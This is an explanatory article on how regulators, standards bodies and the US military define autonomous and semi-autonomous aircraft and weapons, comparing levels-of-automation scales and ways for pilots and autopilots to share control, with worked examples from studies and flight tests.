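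Predictability is also harder to define than it appears in the table. Engineers can train a neural network (software that learns from examples) to recognise obstacles and then freeze its settings. The network may then return the same answer every time it is given the same picture, yet its designers may be unable to predict its answer to a picture unlike any it has processed before. Under Shively's two-part description, the first property makes the network deterministic and the second makes it nondeterministic.

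A predictable machine can also deal with the unexpected. Shively quotes the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which regards systems as autonomous if they can respond to situations that their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. He considers this consistent with his own distinction. But an ordinary route-finding program can take a drone around a storm that no one foresaw, and it will choose the same route whenever it receives the same weather data. The program seems at least modestly autonomous by the laboratory's description, but it counts as automation in Shively's table.

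Predictability isn't much evidence of who is in charge, either. An experienced captain flies a normal approach so predictably that her first officer could describe most of it in advance, but she is still in command. Shively's test does detect whether people made the relevant choices beforehand. If the drone can only fly the corridor that its pilot loaded, the pilot chose the way home, even though she did so before take-off. This seems to me the strongest reason to agree with him about case 2.

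### Definitions by decision-making

Other bodies define autonomy by what a machine can decide on its own. SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an article on an aviation safety website, quotes definitions from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM defines "autonomous" as having "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". An automated system instead carries out a predefined process without needing human intervention, though a person may monitor and override it.

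ASTM's definition covers the half of Yarsley's view that ICAO left out. The machine must make decisions, but it must also have authority, which somebody has to give it. An operator could therefore end a drone's autonomy by requiring it to get approval before changing its route, even if its software was as capable as before. ASTM mentions overriding only for automated systems, but its wording for autonomous ones doesn't rule it out. A drone might have authority on the same terms as a first officer who can decide to fly around a storm while the captain keeps the power to stop her.

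The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, similarly describes an autonomous drone to the public as one that can fly safely without a pilot's intervention, using artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone flies a route its operator set before the flight, and a remote pilot has to take over if something happens that the drone's programming doesn't cover.

EASA's public explanation doesn't match the EU regulation. A drone that can handle any emergency, but has a pilot with a working link, is autonomous by the explanation and not by the regulation. The regulation does count a drone that follows a fixed route with no link as autonomous, while the explanation doesn't. The regulation is the law, so an operator who relied on the explanation could put a flight in the wrong category.

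*Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (2022), a paper Canada and Japan submitted to ICAO's Assembly, contains two meanings of autonomy. They quoted ICAO's 2011 definition and warned that aircraft of this kind might be unable to meet existing rules on responsibility, which presume a human pilot. But a proposed scale of automation in the appendix explains "autonomously" as "without human supervision". This is Newman's test, and a flight can pass it even though a pilot could intervene.

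### What the US military means by "semi-autonomous"

The US military gives "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning, though only for weapons. The current policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines three kinds of weapon system:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
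- An autonomous weapon system can, once somebody activates it, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon is semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if a person chooses its targets. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, prioritize the selected ones, time its own shot and steer itself to the target. The person can choose a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but choosing a type of aircraft is too general to count.

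This definition can give the opposite result to ICAO's, which depends on whether a person can intervene. A "fire and forget" missile can be semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, because a person chose its target before launch. A ship's gun that picks out incoming missiles for itself is autonomous, even with a sailor ready to switch it off.

The department's operator-supervised category is consistent, although Newman would object to it and Yarsley would say that the sailor's switch rules out autonomy. By "without further intervention", the department means that the weapon doesn't need any, and somebody may still be able to intervene. The department also states that its definitions are for the purposes of the directive, so they can't show that Yarsley and Newman are wrong about ordinary English. They do show that an organisation can talk about supervised autonomy consistently and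 attach rules to it.

Under those rules, a weapon's label affects what approval it needs. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt in certain defensive roles against objects rather than people, such as protecting a crewed ship from a sudden missile attack.

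The Department of Defense has also addressed lost links. The 2012 version of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not start choosing new targets if communications failed. ICAO's wording allows a drone to change category when its link drops, whereas this rule required engineers to prevent such a change. The matching paragraph of the 2023 directive doesn't repeat the requirement, although a weapon designed to choose targets after losing its link would not fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

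Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had also deleted "human" before "operator" in the new directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The meaning is much the same, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The categories can still be hard to tell apart. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses Altius drones, which the American company Anduril has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In practice, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator has to make the final decision on each target. The same drone could belong in either category, depending on how its users set it up and what they intend. The article also describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the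 drones arrive. It is uncertain whether drones that tracked down the separate tanks would still be carrying out the operator's choice.

None of this describes how autonomously an aircraft flies. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and doesn't define either word for them. An armed drone could take off, navigate and land without help and still carry a semi-autonomous weapon system, because a person chooses the targets. When a military aircraft is called "semi-autonomous", readers therefore need to check whether the word refers to its weapons or its flying.

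The definitions may also change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Such systems would resemble the operator-supervised category more than the semi-autonomous one.

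### What each definition measures

The table applies the definitions to two unarmed drones. One is the camera drone flying home after losing its link. The other plans its own route using unpredictable software, while a pilot with a working link watches without intervening.

| Definition | Property that matters | Camera drone with no link | Route-planning drone with a pilot watching |
|---|---|---|---|
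| ICAO, autonomous aircraft | Whether the aircraft allows intervention | Unclear | Not autonomous |
| ICAO, autonomous operation | Whether anyone does intervene | Autonomous | Autonomous, read literally |
| EU regulation | Whether the pilot is able to intervene | Autonomous, but the CAA makes an exception | Not autonomous |
| Shively | Predictability, then possible intervention | Automation | Human/autonomy teaming |
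| ASTM | Independent decisions, with authority to make them | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if it has the authority |
| US directive | Who selects the target | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "without intervention", which can mean that nobody can intervene, that nobody does, or that nobody needs to. Calling an aircraft "semi-autonomous" when its pilot can step in is a contradiction only if autonomy requires that nobody be able to intervene. If autonomy depends instead on how often a pilot intervenes, it has degrees, and a flight with two interventions is more autonomous than one with twenty.

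The US directive makes "semi-autonomous" precise in another way, by naming the decision that a person keeps. A civil regulator could do the same by calling a drone semi-autonomous if it chooses its own route but a person always chooses where it lands. Yarsley would still say that no part of this is autonomy, but he would know exactly what the regulator meant.

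## Levels of automation and the case for partial autonomy

Engineers have been ranking ways to divide work between people and machines for about half a century, and their scales are the main support for the idea of partial autonomy. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten ways of sharing a task between an operator and a computer.

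### Ten levels

Aviation researchers later adopted the scale. The table paraphrases a version from the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation for controllers. The last column applies the scale to an invented flight that has to divert because fog has closed its destination.

| Level | What the computer does | Diverting because of fog |
|---|---|---|
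| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot picks an airport from a chart and weather reports |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A screen lists every airport in range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three with clear weather and long runways |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends one airport |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft turns when the pilot presses "accept" |
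| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft turns after 30 seconds unless the pilot presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The aircraft turns and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The aircraft turns, and the pilot has to call up the new route to see it |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | The aircraft turns, with or without a message |
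| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The aircraft turns, whatever the pilot enters |

Up to level 4 on the scale, the computer does more and more of the searching, but the pilot still chooses the airport. She loses that choice between levels 5 and 7. The computer acts only with her consent at level 5, unless she objects at level 6, and regardless of her response at level 7. Between levels 7 and 9, the only change is in what information the computer gives her.

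Saying that either the pilot or the machine does a task would miss these differences, some of which matter a great deal. If the pilot is busy with a sick passenger, an aircraft at level 5 carries on towards the fog until she responds, while an aircraft at level 6 turns away by itself. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to a person or to a machine, but became interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was going on.

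The scale is weaker evidence for degrees of *autonomy*. The word appears only at level 10, where the computer "acts autonomously, ignoring the human". This is close to the usage Newman recommends, in which automation has many levels and autonomy is the highest. The other levels also don't always specify whether a person can intervene. At level 7, the aircraft turns and then informs the pilot, but the scale doesn't specify whether she can turn it back.

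The National Research Council also cautioned that the levels are qualitative and relative, so level 8 isn't twice as automated as level 4. It recommended keeping riskier and less certain decisions at lower levels. For example, a computer can safely transfer an aircraft from one controller to another, but if it sends a clearance to the aircraft, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. A well-designed control centre would therefore, on the Council's advice, use different levels for different tasks.

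### Four stages of one task

Even a single task can be hard to place on the scale. The Flight Safety Foundation puts automation designed for pilots in the middle of a similar eight-level scale, at the level where the machine carries out its suggestion automatically. An airliner's collision avoidance system doesn't fit there, because it normally leaves the pilot to fly the manoeuvre it suggests.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages and allowed each its own level of automation. The collision avoidance system comes out like this:

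1. **Gathering information:** The system picks up signals from nearby aircraft without help, so the level is high.
2. **Analysing it:** The system works out which aircraft will come too close, so the level is again high.
3. **Deciding:** The system recommends one manoeuvre, which is level 4.
4. **Acting:** The pilot flies the manoeuvre, so the level is low.

Suppose we crudely rate these stages 10, 10, 4 and 1. The average is a little over 6, but level 6 means the machine acts unless a person vetoes it, and the system doesn't do that at any stage.

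In 1998, the National Research Council had already proposed separate scales for information, decisions and actions. Its action scale has only two values, manual and automatic. For example, an air traffic controller who accepts a computer's suggested clearance either speaks it to the pilot (manual) or sends it with a single keystroke (automatic). So when engineers divide a task finely enough, some of its parts have no intermediate levels of automation.

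### Autonomy as a spectrum

The US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) task force on autonomous aviation describes it as "a spectrum of capabilities" more than a specific endpoint. At the low end, a remote operator controls an aircraft that does simple tasks in a simple environment. In the middle, the aircraft plans and carries out tasks to meet an objective the operator has specified. At the high end, it completes the most complex objectives and can manage without an operator.

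AIA's spectrum combines the difficulty of the work with independence from people, but the two don't always go together. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) mentions car airbags, which "decide" for themselves when to inflate. An airbag does a very simple task without the driver, so it belongs at the low end of the spectrum for difficulty and near the high end for independence.

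AIA also points out that the newest airliners have some automatic flight-control functions that the pilot cannot disable, and argues that "autonomy" is the right word for them. This is much like Yarsley's requirement that nobody can take over, applied to one function instead of the whole aircraft. AIA expects fully autonomous functions to become more numerous and more sophisticated. Part of its spectrum is therefore a count of functions, each either autonomous or not, and someone who rejects degrees of autonomy could accept that part.

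Describing automation as a spectrum also suits AIA's aims. AIA wants US regulators to change rules that assume a pilot on board, and on a spectrum, pilotless passenger flights look like a further step in a direction aviation has already taken. That doesn't make the description wrong, but removing the pilot may be a much larger step than the others.

The National Research Council used gradual language for a different reason. Its 2014 report recommended research on systems ranging from slightly better autopilots to aircraft that need no pilot, and called them all "increasingly autonomous". The council saw "no absolutes" separating autonomous systems from automatic ones. To show this, it compared advanced automation with advanced autonomy on 17 characteristics and rated them the same on six, such as reacting to the environment. Many of the other differences were in how often a system does something.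 For example, advanced automation "sometimes" responds differently to identical inputs, while advanced autonomy "usually" does. This makes it harder to separate predictable from unpredictable systems, as Shively later did.

Two of the ratings, however, look like absolutes. According to the Council, experience rather than design "never" determines how advanced automation behaves, and advanced automation "never" makes value judgments. By this account, a system that made value judgments, or whose behavior was determined by experience rather than design, could not be advanced automation. The comparison therefore shows a wide grey area between advanced automation and autonomy, but not that there is no boundary.

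The Council also called ICAO's definition of an autonomous aircraft "unfortunate", because designers let operators of unmanned aircraft intervene whenever they are in contact with the aircraft. It suggested replacing "does not allow pilot intervention" with "does not require pilot intervention", which would allow an aircraft with a working override to count as autonomous.

The term "increasingly autonomous" is still in use, for example in ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026). It is a safe term partly because using it implies so little. An aircraft can be more autonomous than last year's model while a pilot still supervises everything it does.

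### Six functions on one flight

AIA describes a spectrum but recommends assessing each function separately instead of giving a whole aircraft one level. It reproduces the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's list of nine pilot functions, including navigation, communication, and detecting and avoiding other traffic. It adds that somebody must always define who has ultimate authority.

The table below does this for six functions on an invented flight. A cargo aircraft with nobody on board carries parcels between two airports, and a remote pilot has a working data link throughout. The last column uses the categories in the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which defines them by task:

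- Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- Alternative automation needs no supervision while it is operating, but the pilot may have to do the task in conditions it can't handle.
- Autonomous automation needs no supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing the task.

| Function | What happens | Who does it | FAA category |
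|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The autopilot follows a route; the pilot watches and can take over | Supervised machine | Supervised |
| Speed | Software sets the engine power; the pilot has no way to change it | Unsupervised machine | Autonomous |
| Traffic avoidance | Software detects other aircraft and steers clear; the pilot could take over but isn't watching | Unsupervised machine | Alternative |
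| Radio | The pilot talks to air traffic control | Human | None |
| Diversion | Software lists the airports in range; the pilot chooses | Human | Assistive |
| Landing | The aircraft lands itself; the pilot watches and can take over | Supervised machine | Supervised |

No single label describes this aircraft well. "Autonomous" doesn't fit how it handles the radio, and "supervised" doesn't fit how it avoids traffic. "Remotely piloted" is correct but would probably mislead people into thinking that the pilot can slow the aircraft down. "Semi-autonomous" is true if it means that machines do some tasks unsupervised, but it doesn't identify which ones.

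Counting the tasks doesn't solve the problem. Imagine a second, otherwise identical cargo aircraft whose software handles the radio unsupervised, while its remote pilot looks out for other traffic through a camera. On both aircraft, the pilot does two tasks, the software does two under supervision, and the software does two unsupervised. But only the second pilot has to keep watching a camera feed.

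It can still make sense to call one aircraft more autonomous than another, even if nobody can say that an aircraft is 60% autonomous. The three arrangements, from least to most autonomous, are human, supervised machine and unsupervised machine. If one aircraft ranks at least as high as another on every task, and higher on at least one, it is reasonable to call it more autonomous. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. The two cargo aircraft will stay unranked until someone decides how much weight to give the radio relative to traffic avoidance.

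The entries in the table can also change during a flight. AIA quotes JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, which defines an autonomous operation as a phase of a flight during which the pilot cannot intervene immediately, "by design and under normal conditions". An aircraft could meet this definition in the cruise but not on approach. Losing the link wouldn't make the flight autonomous, because that is neither part of the design nor normal.

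### The case against whole-aircraft levels

In the FAA conference paper *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022) argues that levels for whole aircraft hide the functions that matter. Logically, an aircraft belongs in a category only if all its functions do. Kaliardos points out that the FAA doesn't use such categories when it approves a new design. Its specialists examine the aircraft's functions, which may number in the hundreds, how the designer has implemented each one, and what the pilot is supposed to do. Some airlines used levels of automation in their operating policies, but many had to revise those policies to match how crews actually used the equipment.

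Kaliardos uses the car industry to show how much a short scale leaves out. The standards body SAE has six levels, from fully manual to fully automated driving. He counts the functional states behind them as follows:

1. Driving has three main functions, which are controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events.
2. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for failures or changed conditions, which makes 3 × 2 = 6.
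3. Each of those can involve checking whether the surroundings are suitable, as well as performing the function, which makes 6 × 2 = 12.
4. Each of those can involve a decision and an action, which makes 12 × 2 = 24.

If either a person or a machine could fill each of the 24 places, there would be 2²⁴ possible arrangements, or nearly 17 million. Most would be absurd, such as a car in which a person decides every steering movement and a machine carries it out only after a failure. But six levels can't distinguish even the sensible ones. SAE's Level 1, for example, covers a car that controls its own speed and also a car that steers itself. Kaliardos accepts that the levels may be good enough to describe cars in general terms, which is what SAE intended.

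An FAA plan for urban air taxis uses a three-level scale of human control. A person "within the loop" always controls the automated systems directly. A person "on the loop" actively monitors them and can take full control. A person "over the loop" monitors passively, and the automation alerts her when she needs to act. Kaliardos finds the boundaries between these levels unclear. Pilots already let the autopilot fly and take over when they choose, which sounds like "on the loop", but alarms also alert them when they need to act, which sounds like "over the loop". The definitions don't specify whether a person over the loop can intervene before the automation alerts her, or where active monitoring ends and passive monitoring begins.

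A committee that advised the FAA on long-distance drone flights defined these terms differently. In its definition, which AIA reprints, a person over the loop supervises but makes no "tactical intervention" during the flight. That is hard to reconcile with a person who must act when the automation alerts her, unless she may change only the overall plan.

Even "high" and "low" can mislead. On the ten-level scale, a higher level leaves the person fewer options, but the Flight Safety Foundation writes in a note on automatic flight systems that high levels of automation give crews more options because they have more modes to choose from.

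Loose terms become a safety problem when regulators attach requirements to them. Kaliardos objects that the drone committee seemed to want its levels to determine pilots' qualifications and drones' equipment. The invented cargo aircraft shows the risk. The committee's Level 2 is for a pilot who directs an aircraft without directly commanding its movements and can intervene when necessary. That describes the cargo pilot's role in navigation but not in speed control, where she can't intervene. A training course based on Level 2 might therefore teach her to correct the speed with a control she doesn't have.

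Kaliardos also regards "autonomous" as a distraction when engineers are defining functions, because people use it in relative and subjective ways. He finds "automate" simpler, since either a person performs a function or hardware and software do. The FAA has since taken much the same position on whole aircraft. It says that designers automate specific tasks "rather than the aircraft itself" and that broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" are a poor basis for setting requirements. But it kept "autonomous" for one category of task and defined it exactly, which suggests that the word distracts mainly when nobody has defined it. The FAA also still uses the older language of levels, as in a research report that recommends rules for a remotely piloted vehicle "Using Two Levels of Automation" (FAA, 2026).

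A list of automated tasks can also leave out how the tasks affect one another. If the cargo aircraft's software turns it to avoid traffic, the aircraft leaves its route, burns more fuel and may no longer be able to reach every airport on the diversion list. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how the systems will behave together. Somebody therefore has to assess the whole aircraft, even if no single level of automation can describe the result.

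### What remains in dispute

Newman can accept the scales as levels of automation, but not of autonomy. He would judge the cargo aircraft task by task, calling it autonomous in speed control and traffic avoidance, not autonomous in navigation or landing, and not partly autonomous in anything. Kaliardos, the FAA and AIA's task force would all accept this method because they also want to look at functions or tasks. Both sides would then have no reason to disagree about what happens on the flight.

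Newman would call traffic avoidance autonomous because nobody is watching, but the FAA calls it "alternative" because the pilot can still do it herself. Yarsley would agree with the FAA that it isn't autonomous. The FAA's vocabulary is more useful here because it separates tasks the pilot can still do from tasks she can't, which affects her training. She needs to stay in practice at avoiding traffic, but she doesn't need to practise a speed control that she can't operate.

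The harder question is whether a single task can be partly autonomous. At level 6, the pilot has a limited time to cancel a diversion. If she has ten minutes, she can clearly intervene, so Newman would say she is supervising if she is watching and willing to act. If she has a tenth of a second, she can't react, so she is only observing. His answer has to change somewhere in between, and any exact cut-off would be arbitrary. He rejects task complexity as a test of autonomy for the same reason. He could reply that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, but that is also true of complexity.

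The power to intervene in one task therefore comes in degrees. Newman can still keep "autonomous" for cases where nobody has that power or nobody is using it to supervise, much as people call a glass "empty" only when it has nothing in it. But he can't show that people who prefer a graded word have misunderstood the machine.

A whole flight can be called "semi-autonomous" as shorthand when some of its tasks are supervised and others are not, just as a road can be partly paved even though every metre is either paved or not.

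But the shorthand is useful only if it is narrow. In a 2021 draft that AIA quotes, SAE defined "semi-autonomous" as a mode in which "the human operator and/or" the unmanned system plans and conducts a mission, with various levels of interaction between them. Because of the "and/or", the definition could include a drone that a person flies by hand from start to finish. To be useful, the shorthand must also exclude an aircraft that does everything itself under constant supervision.

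"Semi-autonomous" is acceptable in a headline or a first description if the writer then lists what the aircraft does unsupervised. It isn't precise enough for a regulation or a training syllabus. For example, an operator who hires a remote pilot for a "semi-autonomous" cargo aircraft still has to tell her whether she needs to watch for other traffic.

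## How a pilot and an autopilot share the controls

Dividing a flight by task, as with the cargo aircraft, works only if one party at a time does each task. But a pilot and an autopilot can both work on the same task, such as keeping the aircraft on its path. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, sort the ways of sharing a task into three types. In traded control, the pilot and the automation take turns. In supervisory control, the pilot sets targets and the automation flies to them. In combined control, both act on the aircraft at the same time.

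| Arrangement | What the pilot sends | What the automation does | What reaches the control surfaces | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | Stick movements, during her turn only | Flies the aircraft during its turn | One party's commands | Whoever has the turn moves the controls; whoever can end a turn has the last word |
| Supervisory | Targets or settings | Works out every movement | The automation's commands | The pilot chooses the aim; the automation moves the controls |
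| Combined | Stick movements throughout | Sends its own commands throughout | A mixture | Depends on what sets the proportions |

On an ordinary flight, an airline pilot uses supervisory control when she sets a new altitude on the autopilot, and trades control when she disconnects the autopilot to land by hand.

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes traded control on a two-seat light aeroplane fitted with software that could fly it. A safety pilot on board could engage the autopilot, or disengage it and fly by hand. On remotely piloted flights, a pilot at a ground station could take over in the same way. Either the pilot or the autopilot flew the aeroplane at a given time, and the pilot decided which, so the pilot had final authority even while the autopilot was flying.

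Eraslan and colleagues use "semi-autonomous" for the usual version of traded control, in which the automation does all the work until conditions exceed its capabilities and a person takes over. They criticize this arrangement, though not the term, because the handover tends to come late and abruptly.

### Choosing the moment to hand over

Their remedy is to time the handover by how much control the aircraft has left. An elevator can move only so far. If the autopilot is already using most of that travel to hold the aircraft steady, there is little left for anything else that goes wrong. Eraslan and colleagues call the remainder the capacity for manoeuvre. For one control surface at one moment, it is

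c = 1 − |u| / u_max

where u is the control input and u_max is its limit. If the limit is 3 units and the autopilot is using 2.4, then c is 0.2. On an aircraft with several control surfaces, the one with the smallest reserve sets the figure.

The signal to take over depends on how fast this reserve is changing, and not on how small it is. Let r be the rate of change, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of r in earlier simulations. The design calculates

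F = (r − m) / 3s

and smooths the result to imitate the lag in human perception. The pilot should take over once F reaches 1 or −1, which means that the reserve is changing in a way that would be very unusual on a normal flight. In one experiment m was 0.028 and s was 0.038, so (ignoring the smoothing) r had to rise above 0.142 or fall below −0.086.

Fifteen people, including one airline pilot, tried this on a laptop with an ordinary joystick. They had to keep a blue ball, which stood for the aircraft's nose, inside a moving orange circle. A simple autopilot with fixed settings flew first. Partway through, the researchers made the simulated aircraft more sluggish and added a 0.2-second delay, then played a sound to signal that the participant should take over. Each person flew three runs, and the sound came at a different time in each. The last column of the table compares the error in the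 ten seconds after the change with that in the ten seconds before it.

| When the sound came | Tracking error | Rise in error around the change |
|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone, simulated) | 478 | Not given |
| 5.5 seconds after the change | 383 | 216 |
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| When F gave the signal, after 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |

People who took over on the F signal did about 27% better than the autopilot alone. That is a modest achievement, since the autopilot could not adapt to the change. The timing mattered less. Eraslan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 348 and 354 is well within the margin of error, although waiting for the signal did better in the last column.

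A second experiment used a milder fault and only three people. The tracking errors were in the same order, but the rise in error was about the same for all three timings (between 196 and 209). The figure for the late signal doesn't measure a handover, because participants took over about 11 seconds after the fault on average and the measurement stopped at ten.

The results for the reserve are hard to interpret. Eraslan and colleagues score each run by dividing the average reserve by a target. With the settings they give, the score can't exceed 1.33, but they report scores between 6.8 and 8.9 for the harsher fault. They presumably used a scaling they don't mention. The autopilot on its own scored highest. It kept plenty in reserve because it wasn't using the elevator effectively, which suggests that a large reserve isn't very useful by itself.

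The experiment also leaves open whether pilots can notice a changing reserve, because a sound signalled when to act. The participants moved the controls after the handover, but they were following an instruction, and its timing was set by a calculation. A pilot who could refuse the handover or take over early would have more final authority than they did.

### Supervising an autopilot that adapts

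In the second design, the autopilot keeps flying after the fault. It is an adaptive autopilot, which continually compares the aircraft's behaviour with a model of how the aircraft should behave and uses the difference to adjust its own settings. The pilot's job is to help it cope when a control surface loses some of its effect. She sends it two numbers:

- The first, μ, sets how strongly the autopilot should hold back from using the last of the elevator's travel.
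- The second is her estimate of how much of the control's effect remains, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

The autopilot treats the last part of the elevator's travel as a buffer. A setting called δ determines the buffer's size. In the tests δ was 0.25 and the limit was 3, so the buffer ran from 2.25 to 3. If the autopilot first calculates a command v that is above 2.25, it sends the elevator this instead:

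u = (v + 2.25μ) / (1 + μ)

Suppose v is 3.25, which is more than the elevator can deliver. With μ at 1, the command becomes (3.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 2.75. With μ at 9, it becomes (3.25 + 20.25) / 10 = 2.35, which leaves more of the buffer free, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely. Eraslan and colleagues call this loss of accuracy graceful command degradation, and they have the pilot balance it against the reserve.

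Ten people from the first experiment took part in the second, this time with a simulated F-16 fighter. They chose μ, from 1 to 20, with a lever on the joystick. Two faults occurred during the flight, the first leaving 20% of the control's effect and the second 15%. On a scale where 1 is the target reserve, runs with the participants' choices of μ scored 1.16. The same type of autopilot without μ scored 0.92, and one with μ fixed at 50 scored 0.81.

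This seems to show that a supervising person helps, but it is less clear that the person's judgement was responsible. During training, the researchers had told participants the best value of μ for each single fault, and in the test a coloured line on the screen showed how severe each fault was. A simple table of values might therefore have done nearly as well as a person. But the values for single faults no longer worked when two faults occurred together, so participants had to adjust them.

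The computer, not the participants, supplied the second number, an estimate of the remaining effect with a built-in error of 0.2. Eraslan and colleagues then simulated the flights again with the same choices of μ but no estimate. They labelled the results with the estimate "Situation Aware Pilot" and those without it "Situation Unaware Pilot". The runs with the estimate went better, which is evidence that a rough estimate of the damage helps the autopilot, but not that pilots can provide one. The study also didn't compare supervisory control with traded control, since the two experiments used different aircraft, faults and tasks.

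Eraslan and colleagues write that participants didn't fly with the joystick, because "the autopilot is always in control". They mean that the autopilot was moving the elevator throughout. By the FAA's definition, the pilot flying would still be controlling the aircraft.

Supervising an aircraft and flying it by hand can also be hard to tell apart. The pilot of a Harrier jump jet had to work a stick, a thrust lever and a nozzle-angle lever during take-off and landing, which engineers called the "three-hand problem". *Taming the Tilt* (Milz, May and colleagues, 2026) describes an electric aircraft with tilting wings that the pilot controls with a single sidestick. She uses it to command how the aircraft should move, and software works out how to set the eight propellers, two tilting wings and four control surfaces. If she lets go, the aircraft continues as it was. In some phases of flight,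 the stick also pushes back against her hand to guide her.

The team at the German Aerospace Center built this for a full-motion simulator and left out wind and failures to study the control concept by itself. Their calculations of the best possible flights suggested that the software added little flight time and that the force in the stick reduced how much the pilot had to move it. The pilot keeps her hand on the stick like any other pilot and decides where the aircraft goes, but the software sets the aircraft's shape, including the angle of its wings. By the definitions above she is supervising, because she supplies targets, even though she may change them several times a second.

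### Mixing two commands

Combined control is the hardest case for anyone who wants to name one party in charge. The simplest way to mix two commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) · u_pilot + a · u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and a is the machine's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose the pilot commands 10 degrees of left bank and the machine commands 20 degrees of right bank, with equal shares. Counting right as positive,

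u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5

The aircraft banks 5 degrees to the right, which neither party commanded. Other shares give other results:

| Machine's share, a | Resulting bank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 degrees left |
| 0.2 | 4 degrees left |
| 1/3 | Wings level |
| 0.5 | 5 degrees right |
| 0.8 | 14 degrees right |
| 1 | 20 degrees right |

The top and bottom rows show traded control. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) similarly treats a switch of authority in robot control as a special case of blending in which one side has all the authority.

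The row for a third is the most worrying. If the pilot turns left and the machine turns right to avoid the same hill, the aircraft flies straight at it, even though each command was safe. Averaging can't settle this choice, just as it can't settle whether to land or go around. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) states more generally that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will end in a collision. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), a simulated robot hit an obstacle even though its human operator was steering almost perfectly, because the operator and the software had sometimes chosen opposite sides.

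The number a describes how the two commands are mixed, but it doesn't measure how much influence each side has. In the worked case the shares were equal, yet the aircraft banked the machine's way because the machine commanded the steeper bank. The pilot could still get her 10 degrees of left bank by commanding 40, since half of −40 plus half of 20 is −10. A pilot who discovers this may start to exaggerate her commands, and software that corrects for errors may respond by commanding more in the other direction.

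When the aircraft banks 5 degrees right, the pilot and the autopilot are both moving the controls. Neither chose that angle, which came from a rule somebody chose. It is more useful to ask who has final authority than who is in charge of the bank. Final authority depends on what sets a and whether the pilot can force it to zero.

### A blend flown on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a blend of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot aboard. They flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. In their system the machine's share isn't fixed. It depends on h, a measure of how much safety margin remains:

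a = e^(−β · max(0, h))

The setting β determines how sharply the machine's share rises as the margin h shrinks. If β is 1, the share is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and 100% when h is 0. The machine always commands the same fallback manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees.

In theory, this resolves the worry about averaging two safe commands. Blending is most dangerous when the pilot and autopilot both still have substantial shares of control near an obstacle, but here the pilot's share falls to zero by the time the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region. The mathematical guarantee holds for a simplified model of the aircraft.

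In one scenario, the engineers set a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700, and told the pilot to try to fly through each. The aircraft stayed inside the limits, and the machine's share of control stayed below 100%, so the pilot always kept some influence. When she pulled away from a limit, she regained her full share within moments. But while she was pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because the machine's share kept rising and falling. The engineers could have reduced this by letting the machine take over more completely near the limit, but they gave high priority to the pilot's authority there.

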